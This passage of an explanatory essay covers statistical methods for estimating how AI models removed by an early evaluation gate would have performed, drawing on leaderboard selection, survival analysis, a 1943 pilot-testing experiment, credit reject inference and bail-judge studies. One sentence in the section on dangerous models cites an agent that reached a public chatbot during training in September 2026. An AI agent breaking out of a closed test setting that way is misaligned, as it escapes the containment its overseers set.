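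A developer can compare passes per candidate before and after introducing a gate without following any removed model. But the candidates and the later stages have to be much the same in both periods, which is hard to ensure when models improve within months. The comparison also needs many candidates. With 200 in each period, the gap between 19% and 15% is only about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,400 candidates in each period. And the comparison is useless if the last stage always keeps the best 30 models, because passes per 200 candidates will then be 15% with or without the gate.

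### High scores that don't last

A test score depends partly on luck. On average, the models with the highest scores have had good luck as well as ability, and those with the lowest have had bad luck. On a second test, the high scorers therefore tend to score lower and the low scorers higher. This effect, called regression to the mean, occurs even though no model has changed.

In the office-work example, each of the 20 models gets 60 trials, and the true success rates have the same spread as before. About 71% of the variation in scores then reflects real differences, and the rest is luck. The best three models would average about 67% in the first stage and about 62% in a long second stage, while the 17 removed models would rise from about 47% to 48%. The gap between the two groups would shrink from about 20 points to 15, but the records would include only the drop in the finalists' scores.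 A developer might conclude that the second stage was harder, or that something had gone wrong with the finalists.

The same effect can make a repair look successful. A model that scores 35% in the first stage would average about 39% on a new set of trials without any repair. So if a developer modifies only the models that failed and then retests them, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

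Chance affects scores less on larger tests. The first phase of the brain-scan benchmark used nearly 9,000 images, which is probably one reason scores hardly changed between the first two phases.

Luck matters more when a developer tests many versions and publishes only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of users, who enter a prompt and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. The researchers found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025.

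To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. A company that published the higher score and withdrew the lower would have removed a model identical to the one it kept. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models in between, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

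The 17-point gap between the identical copies is about what chance would produce, since each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points above its true level. The paper's simulations give larger but inconsistent gains. One passage reports about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20.

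Singh and colleagues could see that private versions were competing but not their final scores, so nobody outside the companies knows how much they gained from private testing. The researchers acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, which makes Aya-Vision and competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on what they think of the site, but it used only two copies.

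Picking the highest scorer also finds models that are truly better. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared picking the configuration with the highest test score out of ten with picking one at random, across 2,047 tabular datasets. Performance was measured by AUC, which is 1 for a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one and 0.5 for guessing. Picking the highest scorer raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, and increased it in 92% of the datasets. In a separate experiment, the gain fell from 0.115 with 50 rows of data to 0.039 with 10,000. Luck should have little effect with that much data, and Roth attributes the remaining gain to real differences between the configurations.

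Testing the winner again on fresh data removes the effect of lucky selection from its score. The brain-scan study did something similar by keeping a quarter of its images for the finalists. But retesting only the winner can't show whether a discarded version was just as good.

### Training runs stopped for looking poor

Some training runs diverge, meaning that the loss shoots up and doesn't recover. To estimate how often this happens when developers stop many runs early, an analyst might use a survival curve, a standard tool in medical research for studies that some patients leave early. To calculate the usual version, the Kaplan–Meier curve, the analyst divides time into short intervals, finds the fraction of runs still in progress that get through each interval without diverging, and multiplies these fractions together. Stopped runs are left out of later intervals, so the method assumes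 that they would have diverged at the same rate as the runs that continued.

Using the records of surviving models to estimate how the removed models would have done is reasonable if a power cut stopped the removed models. It fails if somebody stopped them because they looked poor. This is called informative censoring, which means that observation ends early for reasons related to the outcome.

Suppose 100 runs reach the halfway point without diverging. The developer then stops the 40 that look worst, and 12 of the other 60 diverge later. The survival curve gives a divergence rate of 20% for all 100 runs, regardless of how many of the stopped runs would have diverged. If 24 of them would have, the true rate is 36%. If the stopped runs were slow but unusually steady and only two would have diverged, the true rate is 14%.

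Adjusting for the recorded losses helps if some runs with losses as poor as those of the halted runs were allowed to continue. An automatic rule that halts every run below a certain standard leaves no such runs, so the losses of the halted and surviving runs again don't overlap.

The data can't even reveal whether stopping and diverging were related, as Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. He considered animals exposed to several causes of death. Each animal has a potential survival time for each cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only danger. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and which cause it belongs to. For a training run, the two times are when it would diverge if nobody stopped it and when the developer would stop it if it hadn't diverged.

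The proof constructs an alternative explanation for any set of data. The data give the rate at which animals still alive at each age die from each cause. Causes that acted independently of one another at exactly these rates would produce the same ages and causes of death, in the same proportions, as the real causes. Every set of competing-risks data is therefore consistent with independence, however closely the real causes are linked. Tsiatis warns researchers who assume independence that a good fit to the data does not confirm the assumption.

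Assuming independence wrongly can lead to large errors. In Tsiatis's example, the probability of escaping the first cause until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

exp(−λt₁ − μt₂ − δt₁t₂)

The last term links the two causes. When δ is positive, animals that would have survived one cause for a long time tend to die early from the other. If the first cause were the only danger, the chance of surviving to age t would be exp(−λt). An analyst who assumed independence would instead calculate exp(−λt − δt²/2). With λ = 0.1, μ = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, one set of values Tsiatis used, the true chance of surviving to age 5 is 61% and the calculated chance is 47%. For age 10, the chances are 37% and 14%. Studying more animals wouldn't correct the error, because the calculation already treats the observed death rates as exactly known.

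The theorem applies to what can be learned from the times and causes alone. A developer who wrote the stopping rule already knows that it depends on the loss, and probably knows that the loss is related to divergence, but can't tell from the times and causes how strong that relation is. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which extra information about each case makes it possible to determine its strength. For training runs, that information might be the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. The analyst would then have to assume a particular form for its effect, for example that doubling the learning rate multiplies the risk of divergence by the same factor throughout training.

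## Following a random sample of removed models

A developer can find out how removed models would have done by sending some of them through the later stages. If chance alone picks the models, they will differ from the other removed models only by luck. The developer then needs no assumptions about how early scores relate to later results, or about what reviewers noticed and failed to write down. The method has four steps:

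1. Record the gate's decision on every candidate, with the scores and reasons behind it.
2. Draw removed models with a random number generator, giving each one a known chance of selection that is greater than zero.
3. Send the drawn models through the same later stages as the admitted ones, without telling the assessors which are which.
4. Weight each result by one divided by that model's chance of selection.

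The sample has to be random because people would otherwise pick promising models. If an engineer persuades the company to retest a favourite and it passes, the result is weak evidence about the other 79. Where people assess the models, they also shouldn't know which ones have already failed, because a reviewer who knows may look harder for faults.

In the 200-model example, the gate removed 80 models. Suppose the developer follows 20 of them, each with a one-in-four chance of selection, and 2 pass. Each followed model represents four removed models, so an estimated 8 of the 80 would have passed. That is 10%, which makes the washout share 90%.

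When every removed model has the same chance of being followed, weighting doesn't change the percentage. It matters if the developer follows some kinds of model more often than others. Suppose 30 of the 80 removed models narrowly missed the cut-off and 50 scored far below it. Near misses are more likely to pass later, so the developer follows 15 of the 30, but only 5 of the 50. Each near miss in the sample then counts as two models and each low scorer as ten. If 6 of the 30 near misses and 2 of the 50 low scorers would have passed, the sample will contain, on average, 3 passes from the near misses and 0.2 from the low scorers. The unweighted pass rate is 16%, which is too high because near misses make up three quarters of the sample but less than half of the pool. The weighted count is 3 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 8, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

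But the weighted count is correct only on average. If three near misses pass, the estimate is 6 models when none of the five low scorers passes and 16 when one does.

### How many models to follow

Two passes out of 20 give a very imprecise estimate of the pass rate. If the developer treats the pool of removed models as large, the 95% interval is about 1% to 32%. That range includes the admitted models' pass rate of 25%, so the developer can't rule out that the removed models were just as good and the gate did no better than chance.

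A sample with no passes also leaves a lot of room. If the true pass rate is p, the chance that n followed models all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest pass rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 models, this one-sided 95% limit is about 14%. It is always a little under 3/n, which is easier to remember. A developer has to follow 59 models without seeing a pass to get the limit below 5%, and 299 to get it below 1%.

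These figures come from treating the 80 removed models as examples of everything the gate might remove, which is right for deciding whether to keep using the gate. Someone who cares only about this batch can follow fewer models, because the outcome of each one followed is then known. If 2 of 20 followed models pass, between 2 and 23 of the 80 would have passed, or 2.5% to 29%. Following 42 without a pass is enough to put the batch's pass rate below 5%.

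Following 20 removed models at 180 further trials each takes 3,600 trials, a quarter of the 14,400 that the gate saved. The total will be lower if followed models drop out as soon as they fail something. A developer who can't run that many trials could follow one removed model in 20 and pool the results over time, but would need nearly 1,200 removals, or about 15 batches of this size, to reach 59 followed models. Pooling also works only if the gate, the candidates and the later stages stay much the same, which is doubtful over 15 batches.

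If the last stage keeps the best 30 models instead of using a pass mark, the developer can rank the followed and admitted models together, count each followed model as four, and move down the list until the count reaches 30. This estimates what would happen if the developer restored all 80 removed models at once.

### Several checkpoints of one run

All of this arithmetic assumes that the followed models pass or fail independently. A developer short of removed models may violate this assumption by counting each checkpoint, a copy saved during training, as a separate model. Checkpoints from the same run share a design, a data set and a random seed, and each one developed from the one before, so if one fails the later stages, its neighbours probably will too.

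Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If each run supplies m checkpoints and the correlation between their results is r, then n checkpoints are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. Take 20 checkpoints, five from each of four runs, with a correlation of 0.9. They are worth about 4.3 models, and if none of them passed, the true pass rate could still be as high as 50%, not 14%. The remedy is to draw runs at random and follow the one checkpoint at which the gate stopped each run. Variants that a developer has fine-tuned from the same base model raise the same problem, probably in a milder form.

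### The pilots who failed the entrance tests

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces tried something close to this on people. Applicants for aircrew training took a qualifying examination, and those who passed took about 20 more tests, some on paper and some on apparatus that measured reaction time and coordination. Psychologists combined the results into a score from 1 to 9, called a stanine, for each aircrew job. By then the Army was turning men away at both stages, so it had no training records for low scorers.

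*The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) explains the reasons for the experiment in a chapter by Robert Thorndike, after whom statisticians named the correction for range restriction. The psychologists could already estimate how the rejected men would have done, but they wanted to check the assumptions behind the estimate. They also expected laymen to find real results more convincing than calculations. Some officers objected that the tests seemed to be working well and that a study might expose serious defects.

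Roughly 40 recruiting boards around the country took 1,311 men regardless of their scores on the qualifying examination. The men then took the longer tests and went into pilot training regardless of those scores too. The Army spread them over many classes and schools and left the stanines off their service records, so instructors couldn't tell who had scored badly. According to the Army Air Forces' *Stanines*, a booklet on the testing programme, they were "mixed unrecognizably with the other cadets". Their paperwork did note that they had qualified under a special order, but it didn't reveal their scores.

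Only about 20% of the men earned their wings. DuBois reports these results by score:

| Group | Men | Graduated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the qualifying examination | 520 | 45 | 8.7% |
| Passed the qualifying examination | 751 | 211 | 28.1% |
| Pilot stanine of 1 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Pilot stanine of 2 or 3 | 291 | 16 | 5.5% |

The washout share of the qualifying examination was therefore about 91%, while 80% of all the men failed to graduate. These figures are almost the same as those in the 200-model example (90% and 81%), so here too most of the washout share comes from the difficulty of the later stages. The examination still did better than chance, since it would have excluded 47% of the men who went on to fail and 18% of those who went on to graduate. With 520 men, the graduation rate among those who failed the examination is fairly precise, at between roughly 6% and 11%.

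None of the 150 men with a stanine of 1 graduated. The formula above puts the pass rate for such men below 2%, so the Army lost very few pilots by rejecting them.

By June 1945, the Army Air Forces rejected everyone with a stanine below 7, according to its booklet. In the experiment, 1,143 men started training and 265 graduated, but only 113 of the graduates had stanines of 7 to 9. The later standard would have turned away the other 152, more than half of all the graduates. Of all the men it would have turned away, 84% failed, compared with 77% of everyone who started. By 1945 the Army had more candidates than it could train, so it could accept losing some who would have passed. It gave its training places to men with stanines of 7 to 9, a group in which 57% had graduated in the experiment.

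The experiment also tested range restriction directly. Scores on a test of general information about flying and other subjects had a correlation of 0.46 with success in the early stages of training among all the men, and 0.35 among those who had passed the qualifying examination. For a test of rudder control, the correlation was 0.40 in both groups. The theory predicts this pattern, because the general information test was closely related to the qualifying examination and the rudder test was not.

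To get results sooner, the Army recruited these men on the condition that they skip a college course of several months that cadets normally took before flight training. They may have been unusually keen, and missing the course may have hurt the weaker ones most. Either could have changed the graduation rates, so the rates are not exactly what they would have been if the Army had dropped its tests and changed nothing else.

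An officer later traced 31 men whose results contradicted their scores: 15 who failed despite stanines of 8 or 9, and 16 who graduated despite stanines of 2 or 3. He thought that poor or unsympathetic instructors had contributed to about a third of the failures, and good or considerate ones to two thirds of the successes. He knew each man's result before he asked, and DuBois warns that another investigator might have picked out different causes. Still, if instructors mattered that much, some of the 16 low scorers might well have failed at a different school. A follow-up study counts such men as graduates the tests would have screened out, although they may have been no more able than men with the same scores who failed.

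### Lending to applicants who would normally be refused

Banks could run the same experiment, but they would have to lend money to people they expect not to repay. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample "very costly" for this reason, although the study had one, with actual repayment records for both accepted and normally rejected clients. Most lenders instead infer how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), for example, adds selected rejected applications, labeled with inferred outcomes, to the training data.

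Banasik's *Reject Inference Augmentation and Sample Selection* describes a rare set of loans in which the lender accepted almost every applicant but recorded which ones it would normally have accepted. Researchers could therefore compare a scoring model built from all the applicants with one built only from those normally accepted. Including the outcomes of the applicants who would normally have been refused improved predictions only modestly. One statistical correction recovered a small part of that benefit, and another, called augmentation, seemed to make predictions worse. Missing outcomes can still matter for a washout share, because a scoring model can rank applicants well even when nobody knows how many of those it refuses would have repaid.

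Sampling only the borderline cases limits the losses. A consumer lender in South Africa did this by encouraging its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applications from among those they had narrowly rejected. The clearly rejected applicants had no chance of a loan, so the results can't be extended to them without further assumptions. The officers could also refuse again, so counting only the loans they agreed to make would let their judgement affect who is in the sample. It is safer to compare all the randomly chosen applications, whether or not they were approved, with all the narrowly rejected ones that were not chosen.

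### Recording a decision without carrying it out

The Army's experiment and Banasik's loans are examples of a shadow gate, a gate whose decisions are recorded but not carried out, so every candidate goes on. A shadow gate saves nothing while it runs, but it fills in the whole table for the 200-model example, including the row for removed models, and lets the developer test any number of cut-offs on the same results. It makes most sense before a gate goes live, when the developer has no savings to give up yet. Once the gate is live, a small random follow-up sample can replace it.

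The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has built this kind of trial period into a tool called optstop. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that evaluators usually decide in advance how many times a model will attempt each task, and that many of the later attempts add almost nothing to the precision of the score. The tool stops an evaluation, or part of one, when the interval around the score is narrow enough or has stopped changing. An evaluator can first run the tool on finished results to see whether stopping early would have changed the scores. The next step is a shadow mode, in which the full evaluation runs while the tool reports how much it would have saved, and the last step is to let the tool stop live evaluations.

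In tests on public benchmarks, AISI found that the tool cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% without affecting the estimated scores. AISI notes that the reduction may be smaller when the original plan has fewer trials.

Optstop cuts trials within an evaluation and does not remove models, so these figures are not evidence about washout shares. Checking Optstop only requires comparing a short version of a test with the long version, whereas a developer checking a gate has to compare an early test with later ones that may measure something else, as the brain-scan benchmark's final prompt did. Optstop's trial period and one of its safeguards would also work well for a gate. The safeguard requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the test may exist to find one rare success. A gate that removes models with a small chance of being excellent needs similar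 care, and a follow-up sample of 20 would probably miss the excellent ones.

As with a follow-up sample, the people running the later stages should not see which models the gate would have removed.

### How long to go on following

After following 59 models without a pass, a developer might reasonably want to stop. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works out the best rule for a simplified version of this decision. Candidates arrive one after another, all with the same unknown chance of success. Accepting one earns 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails. Rejecting one earns nothing and gives no information about the chance of success. If that chance were known, the best rule would be to accept whenever it was greater than c.

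When the chance of success is unknown, the best rule depends on how much later rewards count. If they count for less than earlier ones, the best rule is to accept candidates whose estimated chance is above a threshold that starts below c and rises towards it. Early on, it is worth accepting candidates somewhat below c because the results might show that the estimate was too low. As results accumulate, there is less to learn, so the threshold rises. If the estimate ever falls below the threshold, the decision-maker permanently stops accepting candidates, since no new results can arrive to change the estimate. A run of bad luck can therefore exclude a good group for ever, a risk the decision-maker takes to avoid wasting money.

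Wei proves that if the goal is instead the best average over an endless series of candidates, the decision-maker should always keep some chance of accepting, however poor the results so far. The losses from learning, averaged over the series, shrink to zero, while wrongly shutting out a good group lowers the average permanently.

Neither case fits AI development exactly. Wei assumes that the chance of success never changes, but with new training methods, a kind of model that used to fail could start passing. That seems a good reason to keep following a few removed models, perhaps one in 20 or one in 50, even after a long run of failures. A developer with several kinds of model can apply this reasoning to each kind separately and follow more models of the kinds it knows least about.

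### Models that are too dangerous to release

Random sampling means admitting some models that failed the gate. Admitting a weak model wastes some computing time, but the developer can't choose at random whether to give the public access to a model that was removed because it might help someone attack a computer network.

The Army also faced this problem, and it still required the men to pass a physical examination and have no criminal record. The experiment therefore provided no evidence about how men who failed the physical would have done. Even so, 20 of the men had accidents in training planes, and four of the accidents were fatal. Some of the 20 accidents would presumably have happened with the usual cadets, since five involved men with stanines of 7 or more. But men with lower scores were more likely to have accidents (Cucina and Bowling, 2016, *John C. Flanagan's Contributions Within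 and Beyond I-O Psychology*).

A developer can usually run further tests on a dangerous model if it keeps the model in a secure setting. These tests can settle many cases without a release, because a model counts as wrongly removed only if it would have passed every later stage. Suppose the gate removes 10 models as dangerous, and the later stages are several closed tests followed by a trial with real users. The developer runs all 10 through the closed tests, and 8 fail at least one. Those 8 would have been stopped anyway. The other 2 might have passed or failed the user trial, so the washout share for the group is between 80% and 100%.

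For those 2 models, the missing result is also the most important one. A dangerous model that would have passed a trial with users is the best argument for having the gate, but the developer can't run that trial. Closed tests are also risky, as shown by the agent that reached a public chatbot during training in September 2026. The developer should therefore decide before the draw how far each kind of removed model may go, and record the limit. If testing stops at that limit, the model's later result is censored (unknown), and counting it as a failure would make the gate look better than the evidence allows.

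## Comparing stricter and more lenient gates

Developers with two gates that differ in strictness can learn about some removed models without following any of them after removal. The lenient gate admits models that the strict one would have removed, and these marginal models go through the later stages like any others.

Suppose a developer randomly splits 400 comparable candidates into two groups of 200. In one group, the strict gate from the 200-model example admits 120 models, and 30 pass the later stages. In the other, a more lenient gate admits 140, and 34 pass. The groups differ only by chance, so the 20 extra admissions and 4 extra passes come from marginal models, which only the lenient gate would admit. Their pass rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

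Of the 20 marginal models, 4 would have passed, or 20%. That is twice the 10% rate for all 80 removed models, because the marginal models came closest to getting in. Only 4 of the other 60, or about 7%, would have passed.

The 20% figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to relax the gate a little. At 180 further trials per model, the 20 marginal models require 3,600 trials and produce four passes, or 900 trials per pass. The models that the strict gate admits require 720 trials per pass. Abolishing the gate would take 14,400 trials for eight more passes, or 1,800 trials per pass. A developer might reasonably relax the gate without abolishing it.

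### The ratio estimator

Let Z = 1 for candidates that face the lenient gate and Z = 0 for those that face the strict one. As before, D = 1 if the gate admits the model. Let S = 1 if the gate admits the model and it then passes every later stage. The pass rate of marginal models is

[P(S = 1 | Z = 1) − P(S = 1 | Z = 0)] / [P(D = 1 | Z = 1) − P(D = 1 | Z = 0)]

In the example, this is (0.17 − 0.15) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.20. Models that both gates would admit cancel out in the subtractions because they add equally to both groups, and models that both would remove add nothing, so only the marginal models remain. The numerator is the fraction of candidates that are marginal and would pass, and the denominator is the fraction that are marginal. Economists call Z an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes a decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

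The formula is valid only under three conditions. The first is that models are assigned to the gates at random, or nearly so. If the lenient gate happened to get better models, their extra passes would be mistaken for passes by marginal models.

Second, the choice of gate must affect later results only by changing which models get in. This assumption fails if strict reviewers also write detailed comments that help engineers improve the models they admit. It also fails if each group competes for 30 final places, because the formula would then give marginal models a pass rate of zero however good they were.

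The third condition is that the lenient gate admits every model the strict one admits. Suppose instead that the lenient gate admits 30 models that the strict one would remove, but removes 10 that the strict one would admit. If 8 of the 30 and 4 of the 10 would pass, the lenient gate still has a net gain of 20 admissions and 4 passes. The formula gives 4/20, or 20%, but the pass rate among the 30 is 27%.

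Differences in skill can badly violate this condition. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of judges deciding whether people are liable for negligence, where each judge sees 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 590 people liable, 570 of them correctly. Another finds 540 liable, 420 of them correctly. Suppose the judges are review teams, a finding of liability is an admission, and the negligent people are models that would pass. The first team admits 50 more models and gets 150 more passes, so the formula gives a pass rate of 300%. A developer would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller difference in skill could produce a wrong answer that looks sensible.

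Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate is very imprecise, because the formula subtracts one noisy total from another and divides the difference by 0.10, which multiplies any error by ten. With 200 candidates in each group, the standard error of the 20% figure is about 35 percentage points, so the estimate is almost uninformative. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take nearly 10,000 candidates per group.

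A developer can often avoid this by applying both gates to the same candidates. If the lenient gate makes the real decision and the developer records what the strict one would have decided, the marginal models are those on which the two disagree. If four of 20 such models pass, the 95% interval is about 6% to 44%, which is still wide but much narrower. This is easy to do with automatic gates. The ratio is more useful when the gates are human reviewers, who can't easily say what they would have decided about a model that another team handled.

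### Bail judges

The main evidence on these methods comes from judges' bail decisions. Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more defendants than others.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced a method called contraction, which uses these differences to compare a prediction rule with human decisions. It has four steps:

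1. Find the most lenient decision-maker and take all the cases that person received.
2. Rank the accepted cases by the risk that the new rule predicts.
3. Reject the riskiest of them until the acceptance rate matches that of a stricter decision-maker.
4. Count the failures among the cases that remain, divide by all the cases the lenient decision-maker received, and compare the result with the stricter decision-maker's failure rate.

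A developer could use contraction to try out a new early test. The lenient gate admitted 140 models, so the developer ranks these by the new test and drops the lowest 20. Suppose 19 of those 20 had failed later. The remaining 120 models then include 87 failures, or 43.5% of the original 200 candidates. The strict gate also admits 120 models but has 90 failures, or 45%, so the new test does slightly better at the same strictness. The developer doesn't have to guess any missing results, because every model the new test drops has already gone through the later stages.

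Contraction can only make a lenient gate stricter, so the new test cannot readmit any of the 60 models that the lenient gate removed, even if it would have ranked some of them highly. The 43.5% therefore describes the lenient gate and the new test combined, and the new test alone might do better or worse.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used it on bail decisions in New York City. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used an algorithm to choose which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. According to Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, the finding shows that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

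One of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggested larger gains, with up to about 25% less crime and no more people in jail, or up to about 42% fewer people in jail and no more crime. Contraction alone can't support these figures. To reduce crime without jailing more people, the algorithm has to release some defendants whom the judges jailed, so the figures depend on an assumption about how those defendants would have behaved.

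Marginal cases can also show whether a gate is stricter with one group than another. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2017) predicts that marginal white and Black defendants will have the same misconduct rate if judges are unbiased. Comparing all released defendants wouldn't be a fair test, because one group might contain more people who were obviously safe to release. A developer could use the same reasoning to check a five-minute training test, which favours small models. If marginal large models later passed more often than marginal small ones, the test would be too strict with large models.

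### From marginal models to all removed models

Calculating the washout share requires the pass rate of all the models the strict gate removes, not just the marginal ones. A more lenient gate gives a closer estimate of that rate. Suppose a third random group faces a gate that admits 180 of its 200 candidates, and 37 of those pass.

| Gate | Admitted | Passed | Extra models admitted | Pass rate of the extra models |
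|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 120 | 30 | | |
| Lenient | 140 | 34 | 20 | 20% |
| Very lenient | 180 | 37 | 40 | 7.5% |
| None | 200 | 38 | 20 | 5% |

A developer wouldn't have the last row, but could try to predict it from the others. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, did this for New York City defendants. To separate discrimination from differences in risk, they needed the average misconduct risk of all white and all Black defendants, including those in jail. No judge released nearly everyone, which would have revealed these averages. They instead estimated them from how misconduct among released defendants varied with judges' release rates, extending the pattern to a release rate of 100%. They concluded that discrimination accounted for about two thirds of the racial gap in release rates. The method doesn't require strict judges to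 release only people whom lenient judges would also release.

The accuracy of this method depends on how far it has to extrapolate. Pass rates among admitted models are 25% for the strict gate and 24.3% for the lenient gate. A straight line through these two points reaches 22.1% at full admission, which implies that 14 of the 80 removed models would have passed, when the correct number is 8. A line through the lenient and very lenient gates implies about 7. One very lenient gate is therefore more informative than two fairly strict ones, although extrapolating from it to full admission is still a guess.

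Chen and colleagues work out what multiple decision-makers can reveal in general. They assume that assignment to decision-makers is effectively random, that decision-makers differ in whom they accept, and that assignment affects the recorded outcome only through acceptance. These conditions are not enough to determine the outcome rate for everyone. For cases with the same recorded features, a further condition is needed before that rate equals

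Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

Here Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and Y is 1 for a pass. With two gates, the formula is the same as the ratio estimator. The further condition is that switching decision-makers changes a case's chance of acceptance by an amount unrelated to its chance of success. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct if and only if this condition holds.

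The condition holds if the record contains everything relevant to the later result, or if whatever else reviewers notice is unrelated to that result. It also holds if unrecorded impressions raise or lower a model's chance of admission by the same amount under every reviewer. Chen and colleagues think it will often fail in practice, and it clearly fails for the gates in the table. If it held for both pairs of gates, both would give the same estimate, apart from chance. The strict and lenient gates give 20%, which happens to be close to the true rate of 19% for all candidates, but the lenient and very lenient gates give 7.5%. A developer with three or more gates can check the condition by comparing the estimates from different pairs.

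Without the further condition, the data give only a range. The lenient group had 34 passes, and its 60 removed models could all have failed or all have passed, so between 34 and 94 of 200 candidates would pass. The strict gate's washout share could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 95%. The very lenient gate narrows the range to 66%–91%. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can narrow such a range further without more assumptions.

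Chen and colleagues also tested their methods on 10,459 approved loan applications with known repayment records. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned each application to one at random, and hid the outcomes of the applications the officers refused. Software trained using the range predicted repayment better than software trained only on the accepted loans, and its advantage grew as unrecorded information influenced the decisions more. It even did better than software trained using the exact formula when the formula's condition held. They suggest that the ratio is hard to estimate, which fits the large standard error in the two-gate example. But the experiment measured predictions for individual loans, and a method can predict those well and still estimate a washout share poorly.

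Some models will fail every gate, so the overlap condition rarely holds, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. Even the very lenient gate removes 20 models, and comparing the three gates cannot show how those 20 would have done.

### Just above and just below a cut-off

When a fixed score decides who gets something, researchers often compare the people just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores at least 50, students who score 49 and 51 are probably much alike, so a difference in their later earnings is probably due to the scholarship.

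This method doesn't work in its usual form for a gate, because the developer still has to extend the pattern from models above the cut-off to those below it. If 14% of models scoring 50–52 pass later, models scoring 48–50 would probably pass at a slightly lower rate. That is a much safer guess than one about models scoring 30, but it covers only the few removed models closest to the cut-off.

Noise in the early test can help estimate how removed models would have done later. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) treats measurement error in a score as a source of random assignment, with applications to educational and biomedical tests. Two equally good models might score 49 and 51 by luck, and the gate would then remove one and admit the other. The admitted model's later results show how the removed model would probably have done. According to the paper,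 some scores, such as vote shares in close elections, have no obvious measurement error.

AI developers can measure this noise by rerunning the early test many times on all the candidates, including the removed ones. The first run alone decides which models get in. The reruns show how well each model does on the test on average and how likely it was to get in on the first run.

Suppose the cut-off is 50%, the first run has 60 trials, and 100 models each average 48% over many reruns of the early test. About 43 of the 100 would score at least 50% on the first run and advance. If 5 of those 43 pass the later stages, about 7 of the other 57 would have passed too. The early test is usually cheap, so rerunning it costs much less than sending the 57 through the later stages.

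The chance of passing the gate falls quickly as a model's true success rate drops below the cut-off, so the admitted models provide little information about the weaker ones. At a true rate of 40%, the chance is about 7%, so each admitted model has to represent about 14 candidates. At 30%, the chance is about one in a thousand. More trials in the first run make the gate more accurate, but fewer models below the cut-off then pass by chance, which leaves less data for estimating how the removed models would have done.

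The luck must also be unrelated to later results. If later stages reuse the same questions or add the first score to the final one, a lucky model keeps its advantage. Random differences in training are unsuitable because a training run that starts badly may stay behind. Rerunning a test on a finished model avoids this problem, since the model doesn't change. But if the questions stay the same and the model's answers barely vary, the reruns will reveal almost no noise, and the developer will need new questions.

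Noise that enters the records after the decision is a separate problem. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) considers cases where researchers have only an inexact copy of the score that decided each case, such as a year of birth instead of a full date. In its survey of leading economics journals, 23% of papers with this kind of design used a score measured with error. A developer might have this problem if the gate used exact scores but the archive rounds them to whole numbers. A model recorded as 50 could have scored 49.6 and been removed, or 50.4 and been admitted. The paper shows that researchers can ignore the error if they trim the data so that the recorded score correctly shows who was above the cut-off, and if average outcomes change smoothly with the recorded score. In this example, they would drop the models recorded as exactly 50. Rounding in the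 archive doesn't affect which models get in, so it doesn't provide the random variation that noise in the test does.

### Where developers could find differences in strictness

A company that has changed its cut-off may already have suitable records. Suppose it lowered the admission mark from 50 to 45. The models that scored between 45 and 50 after the change are the marginal models. The company's ordinary records include their later results, so it can count how many passed.

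Comparing total passes before and after the change is much riskier, because the candidates or the tests may have changed too. In the two-gate example, passes rose from 30 to 34, and dividing the 4 extra passes by the 20 marginal models gives their true pass rate under the old conditions, 20%. If the candidates had also improved and 40 had passed, the same calculation would give 50%. If the company had instead made the later tests harder and passes had fallen to 28, it would give −10%. New training methods, a revised benchmark or a different language model as grader could each distort the estimate. Counting the marginal models' passes directly avoids the subtraction, but the results still apply only to the candidates and tests of the new period.

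Review teams can provide a comparison within one period, as judges do. The company would assign models to teams at random and record which team decided each case. It should also check whether the teams differ in skill, for example by giving several teams the same small set of models and seeing whether the stricter teams ever admit a model that the most lenient team removes. If each team specialises in one kind of model, the comparison is no use, because differences between the teams' results could come from the models.

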